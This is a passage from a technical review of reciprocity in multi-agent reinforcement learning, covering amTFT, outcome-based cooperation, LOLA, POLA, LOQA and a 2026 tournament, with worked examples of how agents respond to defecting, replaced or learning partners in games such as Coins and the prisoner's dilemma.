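The difference A − B is the loss caused by the new partner itself, which cross-play measures. B − C is the loss from taking over a game in progress, and it can be negative if the old partner left something useful, such as a nearly finished soup. C − D is the loss from outdated memory. The three differences add up to A − D. If the new partner is less capable than the old one, part of A − B is unavoidable. Joint policy correlation avoids this problem by averaging over the same set of policies on both sides of the comparison.

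The objection is weak for the pricing agents. The last two prices make up both the whole state of the game and everything the agents remember. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso averaged their results over all 225 starting states, which include every state in which a replacement could occur. Their test differs from a real replacement mainly because it weights all states equally, whereas a real replacement would usually happen at the high prices the old pair had settled on.

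A partner that switches to an unfamiliar policy can cause the same trouble as a replacement partner. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), for example, tabular pricing agents behaved irrationally after an established rival changed its strategy.

For a recurrent agent in a game like Overcooked, all three losses may matter, and a good cross-play score rules out only a large A − B. A bad score is more informative, because an agent that cannot work with a new partner from a fresh start probably cannot do so halfway through a game, and clearing its memory of the old partner would not be enough to fix this.

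## Reciprocators built from separate cooperative and defecting policies

The pricing agents had not learned a general rule for dealing with a partner that undercuts them. Some researchers write such a rule by hand and use deep reinforcement learning only for the parts that depend on the game: a policy for cooperating, a policy for defecting, and estimates of what each action is worth. The agent follows the rule to switch between the two policies based on its partner's behaviour. It doesn't have to discover reciprocity in training, but it still has to recognise when its partner defects.

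### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Ordinary tit-for-tat doesn't work in a game like Coins, where no single move counts as defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore designed approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which responds to how much the partner stands to gain from each action.

As in the first section, self-play for each player's own points produces the defecting policy, and self-play for the pair's total produces the cooperative one. During the game, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy and computes the partner's gain from each action a₂ that the partner takes in state s:

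d = Q₂(s, a₂) − Q₂(s, a₂*)

Here a₂* is the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. Q₂ is the partner's expected return if it takes the given action now and both players cooperate from then on. The agent can get Q₂ from a trained network or from rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game.

The agent adds each gain to a running total W, the partner's debit. Once W exceeds a threshold T, the agent plays its defecting policy for k steps, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

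V₂(both cooperate) − V₂(both defect for k steps, then cooperate) ≥ αW

V₂ is the partner's expected return from the current state, so the left side is how much expected return the partner loses from the punishment. The factor α sets how large this loss must be relative to the debit. After k steps, the agent clears the debit and cooperates again.

### A partner that defects and then reforms

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, for example, defecting on a cooperator earns the partner 4 points instead of 3, so each defection adds 1 to the debit. Mutual defection earns the partner 1 point instead of 3, so each round of punishment reduces its reward by 2. Suppose that T = 1.5 and α = 2, that later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and that the partner defects in rounds 3, 4 and 5 before reforming.

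| Round | Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points | Debit after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | Punishing |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 onwards | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The debit passes the threshold in round 4. The punishment must reduce the partner's earnings by at least αW = 4 points, which takes two rounds. From round 3 to round 6 the partner earns 9 points, instead of the 12 it would have earned by cooperating throughout. With α = 1, the punishment would last one round and the partner would only break even, so α must be greater than 1 for defection to lose points.

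A harsher punishment can also start a cycle of retaliation. Suppose the partner is another amTFT agent and its defections in rounds 3 and 4 were accidents. Under the basic rule, the partner cannot tell a punishment from an unprovoked defection, so it counts the agent's defections in rounds 5 and 6 as gains of 1 each. Its own debit total reaches 2, and it punishes the agent in rounds 7 and 8. The agent retaliates in rounds 9 and 10, and so on. Each player then averages 2 points a round, like two tit-for-tat players after a single mistake. With α = 1, the first punishment would last only one round, too short to reach the partner's threshold, and cooperation would resume.

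A single accidental defection goes unpunished with either value of α, because a debit of 1 is below the threshold. This corrects the main weakness of ordinary tit-for-tat. But cooperation doesn't reduce the debit, so a second accident triggers punishment even a hundred rounds later.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT with fixed partners and with a partner that was still learning, but not with one that defects and then starts cooperating during a game. The rule implies that amTFT would resume cooperating with such a partner, but this has not been measured directly.

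### Why Grim trigger fails in Coins

Grim trigger is a simpler way to combine the same two policies. It cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects for the rest of the game. In theory, this severe punishment can sustain cooperation at lower discount factors than tit-for-tat can. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyzes a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 5 instead of 4. In that game, steady cooperation is a partner's best reply to grim trigger if the discount factor is at least 1/2, but tit-for-tat requires at least 2/3 because its punishment lasts only one round. With a discount factor of 0.6, a partner facing tit-for-tat earns more by alternating between defection and cooperation (7.81) than by always cooperating (7.5).

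In Coins, two amTFT agents scored 63 points each, close to the 68 of fully cooperative pairs, while two Grim agents scored 2 each, the same as selfish pairs. Grim counted any action as a defection if its own cooperative policy would not have taken it. It therefore began defecting even against a partner that always cooperated, and finished that match with 109 points to the partner's −56.

Two cooperative players can choose different actions. For example, one might reach its own coin by going up and then left, and the other by going left and then up. If both routes are equally long, the partner gains nothing by choosing one over the other, so d is close to zero and amTFT keeps cooperating. But taking the agent's coin earns the partner an extra point, so the debit rises. Because amTFT evaluates actions by their value, it can keep cooperating with a new partner that cooperates in an unfamiliar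 way.

The threshold T is still necessary because the value estimates are imperfect. If T is very low, small errors add up until the agent punishes a partner that has done nothing wrong. A high T lets a partner gain almost T points by defecting before the agent punishes it, and the partner can keep those points if it then stops defecting.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, found that long rollouts made the debit so noisy that their version of amTFT detected defections that had not happened. They solved this by comparing only the immediate rewards of the partner's action and the cooperative one. This removes the noise but would miss a defection whose reward comes later.

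### When cooperation has more than one meaning

Judging by value also requires the two players to agree on which outcome counts as cooperative. Stastny and colleagues tested this in a version of Coins with two kinds of coin. Both players have to step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one benefits more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin".

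The players earn the highest total reward by always collecting cooperation coins together, so an agent trained to maximise that total treats this as cooperation. An agent also trained to value equality expects the worse-off player to sometimes take a disagreement coin.

The researchers scored each pair from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best result by either standard. Separately trained pairs scored 0.82 if both maximised the total and 0.95 if both aimed for equality. Mixed pairs scored 0.92 with the roles assigned one way but only 0.12 with the roles reversed. In the low-scoring case, the worse-off player was probably the one that aimed for equality. It would then have taken disagreement coins that were fair by its own standard, and its partner would have punished it for taking them.

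Letting one or both agents accept either standard raised the score from 0.12 to between 0.69 and 0.91. When a partner appears to defect, these agents first check whether its behavior fits the other standard. If it does, they choose a standard again at random instead of punishing. However, a partner can exploit this flexibility by always insisting on the standard it prefers. The result means that even a well-designed reciprocator may punish a new partner that is trying to cooperate.

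### Judging a partner by results

To use amTFT, an agent has to see what its partner does and know what the partner is rewarded for. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, drop the first requirement during play by having the agent look only at its own rewards. Their agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold and defects while it is below:

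threshold = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

ρ_CC is the agent's average reward per step when both players cooperate, and ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates and the partner defects. In this formula, α sets how lenient the agent is. In practice, the agent simulates games of both kinds and bases the threshold on a low percentile of the cooperative ones, to allow for bad luck.

The researchers tested the agent in Fishery, a game in which two players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, and those that swim across mature and are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the partner. The agent kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with defectors.

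They also compared it with amTFT in a modified Pong, in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the partner loses 2. Players cooperate by hitting the ball back and forth without trying to score. In a "risky" version, the partner of a player who scores has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is the same.

| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Safety | Partner's gain from cooperating | Score with a copy (risky) | Safety (risky) | Partner's gain (risky) |
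|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defects | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| Outcome-based agent | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |

Safety is the agent's score against a defector minus what a defector would score in its place, so values near zero mean the agent is hard to exploit. The partner's gain is what it earns by cooperating with the agent minus what it earns by defecting.

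In ordinary Pong, both reciprocators made cooperation the better choice for the partner. In risky Pong, the outcome-based agent no longer did, since it has a 59% chance of losing nothing even after a defector has scored five times. amTFT responds to the expected effect of an action, so luck matters much less. But its score with a copy of itself was below zero in both versions, possibly in part because of mistaken punishments.

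Neither experiment had partners that switched, but the averaging rule suggests that the outcome-based agent would respond slowly to a late switch. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma with α = 0.1. It averages 3 points with a cooperator and 0 with a defector, so its threshold is 2.7. If the partner cooperates for 100 rounds and then starts defecting, the agent's average takes 12 rounds to fall below 2.7. After 1,000 rounds of cooperation, it would take 112. The delay grows with the number of rounds the partner cooperated, as it does for an agent using Hedge, although this agent keeps no belief about its partner.

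The agent can also be slow to resume cooperation. If the partner in the 100-round example defects for another 100 rounds after the agent responds, the partner must then cooperate for 133 rounds, while the agent defects, before the average is back above the threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that a partner can shorten this period by giving the agent extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize". An amTFT agent with the settings used earlier would have resumed cooperation after two rounds of punishment.

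### Estimating how cooperative a partner is

Instead of adding up gains or rewards, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, trained a recurrent network to estimate a partner's degree of cooperation from a sequence of game screens. They first trained a cooperative policy π_c and a defecting policy π_d, then blended their action probabilities to produce everything in between:

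π_w = wπ_c + (1 − w)π_d

A partner with w = 1 cooperates fully and one with w = 0 defects fully. The network trained only on these two extremes, but its estimates for partners with w between 0 and 1 were nearly linear in the true values.

During play, the agent smooths the network's estimates over time and then plays a blend slightly more cooperative than its partner's. This allows two agents that both start by defecting to lead each other back to full cooperation, which two tit-for-tat players could not do. In tests, pairs of these agents reached full cooperation from every combination of starting policies. They took longer in Fruit Gathering than in Apple-Pear, a game where each player prefers one of two fruits and defects by taking both.

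Wang and colleagues then tested the agent with a partner that alternated between full cooperation and full defection. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair earned more together than if the agent had always defected. Detection became less accurate when the partner switched more often, because the partner might already have switched again by the time the agent adjusted. They give no figures for this effect.

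These switches mostly, and perhaps always, happened between episodes. In Apple-Pear, the partner switched every 50 to 200 episodes. For Fruit Gathering, the main text gives an interval of 100 to 500 episodes, but the captions to the results give it in steps. Even if the captions are right, the switches would have fallen within an episode only if test episodes were longer than training episodes, which lasted at most 100 steps, because every interval was a multiple of 100. The agent carries its estimate from one episode to the next, so the test covers how it handles outdated memory, but probably not how it handles a partner that changes partway through a game.

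The settings for Fruit Gathering indicate roughly how the agent would handle a switch within an episode. The network takes the last 50 screens as input, and each new estimate has a weight of 0.02 in the smoothed estimate. Even if the network recognised the switch at once, the smoothed estimate would take 35 steps to fall halfway from full cooperation to full defection and 114 steps to fall nine-tenths of the way. This delay doesn't grow with the time spent with the old partner, as the outcome-based agent's does, but it is still too long for a partner that changes every few steps.

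Agents with a sound rule for responding to defectors can still fail if they detect defection poorly. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) extended the two-policy design to a four-player coin game. When the experimenters told the agents how cooperative each player had been, agents playing in reciprocal pairs lost 0.4 points per 100 steps to defectors, compared with what a defector would have earned in their place. When the agents had to infer this from the value of each player's actions, they lost 13.2 points, almost as much as the 15.2 lost by agents that always cooperated. They still cooperated well among themselves, so a test without defectors would not have revealed the problem.

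### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, propose a reciprocator that doesn't need to know its partner's rewards because it values its partner's position as if it were its own. This is reasonable only if both players have the same actions and the game works in much the same way for each of them.

The agent first trains a model to predict how its partner will respond to each action the agent might take. A recurrent network summarises the partner's past behaviour as a few numbers, z, and a second network predicts the partner's response γ(a₁) from z, the state and the agent's own action a₁. The agent then learns a cooperative and a defecting policy from two versions of its Q function:

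Q_C = Q(s, a₁, a₂) + α_C Q(s, γ(a₁), a₁)

Q_D = Q(s, a₁, a₂) − α_D Q(s, γ(a₁), a₁)

The last term in each line swaps the players' roles to estimate the partner's return with the agent's own Q function. The weights α_C and α_D set how much this estimate counts. The cooperative policy is meant to raise the partner's return as well as the agent's own. The defecting policy is meant to lower the partner's return, so it is more hostile than the selfish policy in amTFT.

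To choose between the policies, the agent uses a cumulative sum, a standard tool for detecting changes in a stream of data:

G ← max(0, G + δ)

At each step, δ is the value the agent would expect if the partner were following the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value it gets from the partner's actual move. If G exceeds a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, resets G to zero and cooperates again. Since G can't fall below zero, a partner can't offset later defection by cooperating first, as it can with the outcome-based agent.

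The partner's action doesn't affect the last term of Q_C, so that term cancels out of δ. The total therefore measures the agent's own losses, whereas the debit in amTFT measures the partner's gains. A clumsy partner that harms the agent without benefiting would build up no debit under amTFT, but this agent would eventually punish it. In a long game, the agent is also likely to punish a cooperative partner by mistake. If the cooperative policy is partly random, δ averages zero with a perfectly cooperative partner but varies from step to step, so the total, which can't fall below zero, will eventually cross any threshold.

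During training, the method penalises rapid changes in its estimate of the partner, as MeLIBA does. But Morri and colleagues measure each change against a fixed spread, so the penalty doesn't grow as the agent becomes more certain. This should make the estimate less likely to get stuck after a long time with one partner, though the experiments don't test that.

In the main experiments, the partner was an ordinary PPO agent that kept learning. Three of the games were repeated matrix games: the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 points less. Players who try to undercut each other end up with 2 each, although both would get 10 by naming 10. The table gives the two players' combined reward at the end of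 training, both for reciprocators whose policies were trained in advance and then frozen and for reciprocators that learned their policies while playing.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with frozen reciprocator | PPO with learning reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

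In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent needed to be able to defect. A version that always cooperated earned 0.7 points, while its PPO partner earned 3.7.

The fourth game, CleanUp-Lite, gave a different result. Apples grow in an orchard only if someone cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns nothing. Each player can also "zap" the other, removing them from play for five rounds. Two PPO agents earned 14 points together. A PPO agent earned 16 with the switching reciprocator and 18 with the version that always cooperated. These averages come from five runs, and the differences are small compared with the variation, so the order may be due to chance. But the switching agent zapped far more often without any clear benefit. Zapping a partner removes someone who could be cleaning the river, so it harms both players.

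None of the four games tests a sudden change of partner. The PPO agent's policy only drifts as it learns. The matrix-game results show that the reciprocator can draw this drifting partner into cooperation during training and then cooperate nearly all the time. They don't show how many steps it would need to respond if an established cooperator began to defect halfway through an episode, or to forgive that partner afterwards.

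## Reciprocity that emerges in training, and its response to errors and strangers

An agent can also learn to reciprocate without a researcher writing the rule. Self-interested learners rarely do so, and the prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows why. Cooperating always costs a player 1 point in the current round (3 instead of 4, or 0 instead of 1), while a partner's cooperation is always worth 3 points. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 point now and gains 3γ(p − q) on average in the next round. Cooperation therefore pays for the partner only if

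3γ(p − q) > 1

With γ = 0.96, p has to exceed q by about 0.35. New networks act almost at random, so each agent's p and q start near 0.5 and its partner learns to defect. To avoid this, an agent needs some incentive to raise p and lower q.

### Learning from the partner's predicted step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) built this incentive into training with a method called LOLA, after the title of their paper, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner adjusts its weights θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the partner's present weights θ₂. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

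V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Δθ₂ is the learning step that the agent expects its partner to take next. ∇₂V₂ is the change in the partner's weights that would raise the partner's own return fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The partner's best direction depends on how the agent behaves, so the agent can alter it. The update has two parts:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first part is ordinary learning with step size δ. The second part combines how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy with how far the agent can influence that change. In the example above, the second part gives the agent a reason to widen the gap between p and q, because a wide enough gap moves the partner towards cooperation on its next step.

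In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA pairs learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time when they could calculate returns exactly and 66% of the time when they had to estimate them from play. The agents changed their weights only between episodes, so within an episode, a trained agent's reciprocity is a fixed response to the previous round.

LOLA was less reliable with deep networks. In the original Coins experiments, about 80% of the coins agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when agents had to infer the partner's policy from its actions. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reported in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that the original code had always resolved ties in favour of the red player, which made those results impossible to reproduce. In their corrected version of the game, LOLA agents soon learned to always defect.

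They traced part of the problem to the way LOLA measures a step. Two networks can behave identically with different weights, yet the same LOLA update can change their behaviour in different ways. Their method, POLA, limits the change in behaviour instead of the change in weights. The agent looks for new weights θ that maximise

V₁(θ, predicted partner policy) − βD(π_old, π_θ)

D measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old policy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. The agent predicts its partner's step in the same way. Solving this exactly is usually impractical, so POLA approximates the solution with many small steps.

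The table shows how often trained agents cooperated in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1/3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2/3 and the cooperator loses 1/3. The "tabular" agents store one probability for each situation. Each entry is an average over both players and 20 training runs.

| Agent | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected |
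|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, tabular | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| POLA, tabular | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

With neural networks, POLA agents almost always kept cooperating after both had cooperated, while LOLA agents did so less than half the time.

### What happens after one mistake

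The policy in the tabular LOLA row is exact tit-for-tat. If two agents with this policy play each other, one accidental defection makes them take turns defecting for the rest of the game, like the tit-for-tat players in the first section.

Two tabular POLA agents usually start alternating too, but they can escape. After a one-sided defection, the player that defected cooperates with probability 0.96 and the other with probability 0.08. The next round has three possible results:

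- Both cooperate, with probability 0.96 × 0.08 ≈ 0.077.
- Both defect, with probability 0.04 × 0.92 ≈ 0.037.
- Only one defects, with probability of about 0.886, and the pair faces the same odds again.

The alternation first ends in mutual cooperation with probability 0.077/(0.077 + 0.037), or about 0.68, and otherwise in mutual defection. It lasts about nine rounds on average. Mutual defection isn't permanent, because each player then cooperates with probability 0.13. Including the cases where the pair falls into mutual defection first, it takes about 14 or 15 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation.

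This forgiveness also makes the tabular POLA agent easier to exploit. Against a partner that always defects, the same probabilities imply that it still cooperates in about 12% of rounds over a long game, whereas the LOLA agent cooperates only in the first round.

The calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because individual agents may not have these average probabilities. The neural POLA agents' average of 0.45, for example, could arise if every agent forgives a defection about half the time, or if nearly half the agents always forgive and the rest never do. In the second case, some pairs would recover at once and others might alternate for a very long time.

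### Rewarding an agent for matching its partner

LOLA and POLA agents learn to reciprocate because it influences a learning partner. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) rewarded reciprocity directly. They trained "imitators" alongside "innovators", which cared only about their own points. Besides its points from the game, an imitator received

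−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

N measures how nice each player has recently been. In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand, for example by counting how often a player removed waste from the river in Cleanup, a larger version of the river-cleaning game described earlier. In the other, a network learned to estimate it. The niceness of an innovator's action a in state s is

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

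V(s) is the imitator's expected return when the innovator is in state s, and Q(s, a) is that expected return once the innovator has chosen a. N adds up these values with less weight on older actions, so a player's past defections gradually matter less. The imitator also applies the network to its own actions, which works only if both players have the same options and payoffs.

In Coins, the network learned to give an average score of −0.35 to taking the partner's coin and nearly zero to everything else. In Cleanup, where one innovator played with four imitators, the innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined in. The group earned far more than five selfish agents did.

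To measure how strongly imitators followed the innovator, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict every player's actions from recorded Cleanup games. They then measured how much information about one player the network used to predict another's actions.

| Imitators' measure of niceness | Innovator's influence on imitators | Imitators' influence on innovator | Imitators' influence on each other |
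|---|---|---|---|
| Defined by hand | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Learned | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Among selfish agents the figure was 0.27. Imitators trained with the hand-defined measure therefore followed the innovator closely, but the learned measure produced only slightly more influence than selfish agents have on each other. These numbers measure how much one player's behaviour helps predict another's. A more direct test would force the innovator to stop cleaning partway through a game and count how many steps the imitators take to respond.

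The imitation reward is highest whenever both players are equally nice or equally nasty. If a mistake led two imitators into mutual defection, only the points from the game would give them a reason to leave it.

The researchers put together several copies of an innovator that had trained with imitators and let them keep learning. The copies soon stopped cleaning. The innovator's cooperation depended on partners that reciprocated. But the copies stopped cleaning over further training, so the result does not show how an innovator that was no longer learning would behave if its imitators left during a game.

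### Strangers in the Coin Game

In a cross-play test, a stranger may exploit a reciprocator, or the reciprocator may mistake a cooperative stranger for a defector. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) tested mainly for exploitation in *Best Response Shaping*. They argued that LOLA and POLA look only a few learning steps ahead, so a partner that keeps optimising for longer may find a weakness. Their agent trains against a "detective", a network that examines the agent's policy and learns the most profitable reply to it. The agent learns to behave so that this reply is to cooperate. It also trains against itself so that it cooperates with agents like itself.

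The researchers tested the agents on a three-by-three version of Coins lasting 50 steps. One test partner always went for the nearest coin, whatever its colour. Another used a search program that simulated many continuations of the game against the agent before choosing each move. The table also includes LOQA, a later method from the same group, which Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues tested in the same kind of game (*LOQA*, 2024). A LOQA agent assumes that its partner tends to choose actions with high Q values, and learns to respond in ways that change those values.

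| Agent | Reward per step with itself | Reward per step with a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.34 | −0.31 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| LOQA | 0.30 | −0.05 |

POLA agents protected themselves best against the partner that always defected. Yet the search program earned more from them by sometimes defecting than by always cooperating. It cooperated fully with the Best Response Shaping agents. An agent can therefore respond well to constant defection and still be exploited by a partner that chooses when to defect.

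Small differences between reciprocators can also prevent cooperation. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, Aghajohari and colleagues found that Best Response Shaping produced tit-for-tat, but without its self-play part it produced agents that defected first and then copied their partner. Two of these agents would defect for the whole game. If one met an ordinary tit-for-tat player, which differs only in cooperating first, they would take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do after one defects by mistake.

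Success in training can also weaken reciprocity. Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that when LOQA agents trained for too long in the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated without interruption in nearly every game and became less likely to retaliate against a defection, because they had stopped getting practice with defectors. This is another example of the problem of unfamiliar states, and testing the agents against other cooperative agents would not reveal it.

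### The 2026 tournament

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, in which a trained network uses an agent's record of each match to update the agent's policy for the next one. A tournament paired DUOS with earlier methods in five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds and could learn between matches. Each player earned 3 points a round for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting alone.

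The Reciprocator, which Zhou, Hong and Kao published in 2024, was one of the earlier entrants. It adds a reward for returning a partner's help or harm in kind. The table gives the row player's average points per round against four of the entrants. LOLA and POLA had to infer their partner's policy from its actions, while the Reciprocator could read that policy and play practice matches against it.

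| | LOLA | POLA | Reciprocator | DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LOLA** | – | 1.34 | 2.72 | 2.76 |
| **POLA** | 1.39 | – | 2.28 | 1.48 |
| **Reciprocator** | 2.47 | 1.24 | – | 1.82 |
| **DUOS** | 2.58 | 1.28 | 2.53 | 2.93 |

DUOS agents cooperated almost fully with each other, including with agents from separate training runs. No pair of different methods came close to 3 points each. LOLA and POLA mostly defected against each other, although both were designed to produce reciprocity. LOLA did better with the Reciprocator and DUOS. Each of those pairs earned a combined total of more than 5 points a round, which alternating defections alone could not produce, so both agents must sometimes have cooperated in the same round.

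These low scores don't all come from meeting strangers. When each method played with a copy of itself, POLA scored only 0.06, LOLA 0.43 and the Reciprocator 0.62, on a scale from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best. Agents in the tournament started learning afresh with each partner, and 50 matches may have been too few for the slower methods to learn to cooperate with anyone.

DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma with an average of 2.18, ahead of LOLA with 1.96, largely by exploiting a simple learning partner rather than by reciprocating better than the others. Against that partner, it ended up defecting in most rounds while the partner cooperated in 93% of them, and it scored 3.96 points a round. Without those matches, its lead over LOLA falls from 0.22 to about 0.10.

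Cooperation between strangers was even rarer in the tournament's version of Coins. None of the ten pairings of different methods earned more than a combined 0.02 points a step, which is about what two greedy players would get. These pairs had only 16 short episodes to learn. In its original paper, the Reciprocator needed about 25 episodes to have an effect.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether they could reproduce each method's published results before letting it enter. For the methods most relevant here, they found:

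| Method | What they tried to reproduce in the prisoner's dilemma | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Average reward of −1.06 with exact returns | −1.04 |
| POLA | Output of the original code | Matched |
| Reciprocator | Its effect on a learning partner | 0 of 8 runs with the published formula, 8 of 8 with the released code |
| LOQA | A policy similar to tit-for-tat | 1 of 3 runs with the published settings, 0 of 3 with those in the released code |
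| Advantage Alignment | A reciprocal policy | 0 of 6 runs |

Like LOQA, Advantage Alignment (2025) uses estimates of the partner's values. The failures cast doubt on how reliably these two methods learn reciprocity, but three runs per setting is a small sample, and the check of LOQA did not cover its results in Coins. The tournament did not include either method or Best Response Shaping.

### When the partner changes halfway

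All these tests introduce the stranger at the start. In the tournament, each pair stayed together for all 50 matches. In the earlier Coins tests, the constant defector defected from the first step, so the results don't show how the agents would treat a partner that cooperated for 25 steps and then stopped. Researchers have rarely tested learned reciprocators by replacing their partner partway through an episode.

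For the tabular agents, the published probabilities can be used to predict what happens when a LOLA agent and its partner are both defecting and another LOLA agent replaces the partner. The newcomer has no memory of the game, so it starts by cooperating. The original agent still remembers mutual defection, so it defects. In the next round the newcomer retaliates while the original agent cooperates, and the two alternate for the rest of the episode. If the experimenter had cleared the original agent's memory when the partner was replaced, both agents would have cooperated from then on. The entire loss therefore comes from the original agent's outdated memory, which covers only one round.

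If the old pair had been cooperating, the replacement would cause no trouble, so a test that replaces partners only during cooperation would miss the problem.

Two tabular POLA agents would usually start the same way. In the first round, the newcomer cooperates with probability 0.94 and the original agent defects with probability 0.87, so there is an 82% chance of both. They would then take 14 or 15 rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation, the same as a pair recovering from a mistake.

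The recurrent POLA, LOQA and Best Response Shaping agents that play Coins are harder to predict because they can remember much more than one round. They might spend longer punishing a newcomer for an old partner's defections, or they might detect from the newcomer's first few moves that something has changed. Their training gave them little reason to learn to detect such a change, since each partner stayed for the whole episode.

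## Partners that keep learning

A partner that is still learning changes in response to how the focal agent plays, because it adjusts its weights to earn more against that behaviour, whereas a partner that switches policy on its own schedule does so however the focal agent plays. The focal agent can therefore cause a learning partner to change in a way that harms it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) states that rational agents will exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally.

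### How a frozen cooperator loses its partner

Suppose that a frozen agent always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Its partner is a very simple learner with one weight, θ, and cooperates with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The partner earns 3 points when it cooperates and 4 when it defects, so its average per round is

3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p

It earns more by lowering p. If it moves θ after each episode in the direction that raises its average fastest, with a step size of 1, the update is

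θ ← θ − p(1 − p)

The table follows a partner that starts out cooperating 90% of the time.

| Updates | Partner's chance of cooperating | Partner's points per round | Agent's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 3.51 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 3.80 | 0.61 |
| 27 | 0.10 | 3.90 | 0.29 |

The partner's occasional defections earn an extra point and go unpunished, so each update makes defection more likely, and the next episode contains more of it. The first update lowers the partner's probability of cooperating, p, only from 0.900 to 0.892, so within any one episode the partner seems to have a fixed policy. A frozen agent whose memory resets between episodes has no record of the decline.

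If the agent is also learning, it discovers that defecting earns 1 point more, and the partner's earnings fall from nearly 4 points a round to 1. Both players end up worse off than when they started, although each update improved a player's results against the other's policy at the time.

Against a frozen tit-for-tat player, the same learning rule raises p instead of lowering it. The tit-for-tat player copies the partner's last move, so it also cooperates with probability p, and the partner's long-run average payoff becomes 1 + 2p.

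### The teacher experiment in Coins

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in Coins by training a new selfish agent against a "teacher", a player whose policy was fixed. When the teacher always cooperated, the agent learned to exploit it by taking its coins. When the teacher used approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which punishes a partner in proportion to its gains, the agent learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than two selfish agents do. When the teacher always defected, the agent also became selfish, but slowly, because the teacher reached the coins so quickly that an untrained agent had little to learn from.

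The scores from their tournament of fixed strategies show what the learner stood to gain or lose with each teacher:

| Teacher | Partner's score if it cooperates | Partner's score if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 109 |
| amTFT | 65 | 32 |
| Always defects | −56 | 2 |

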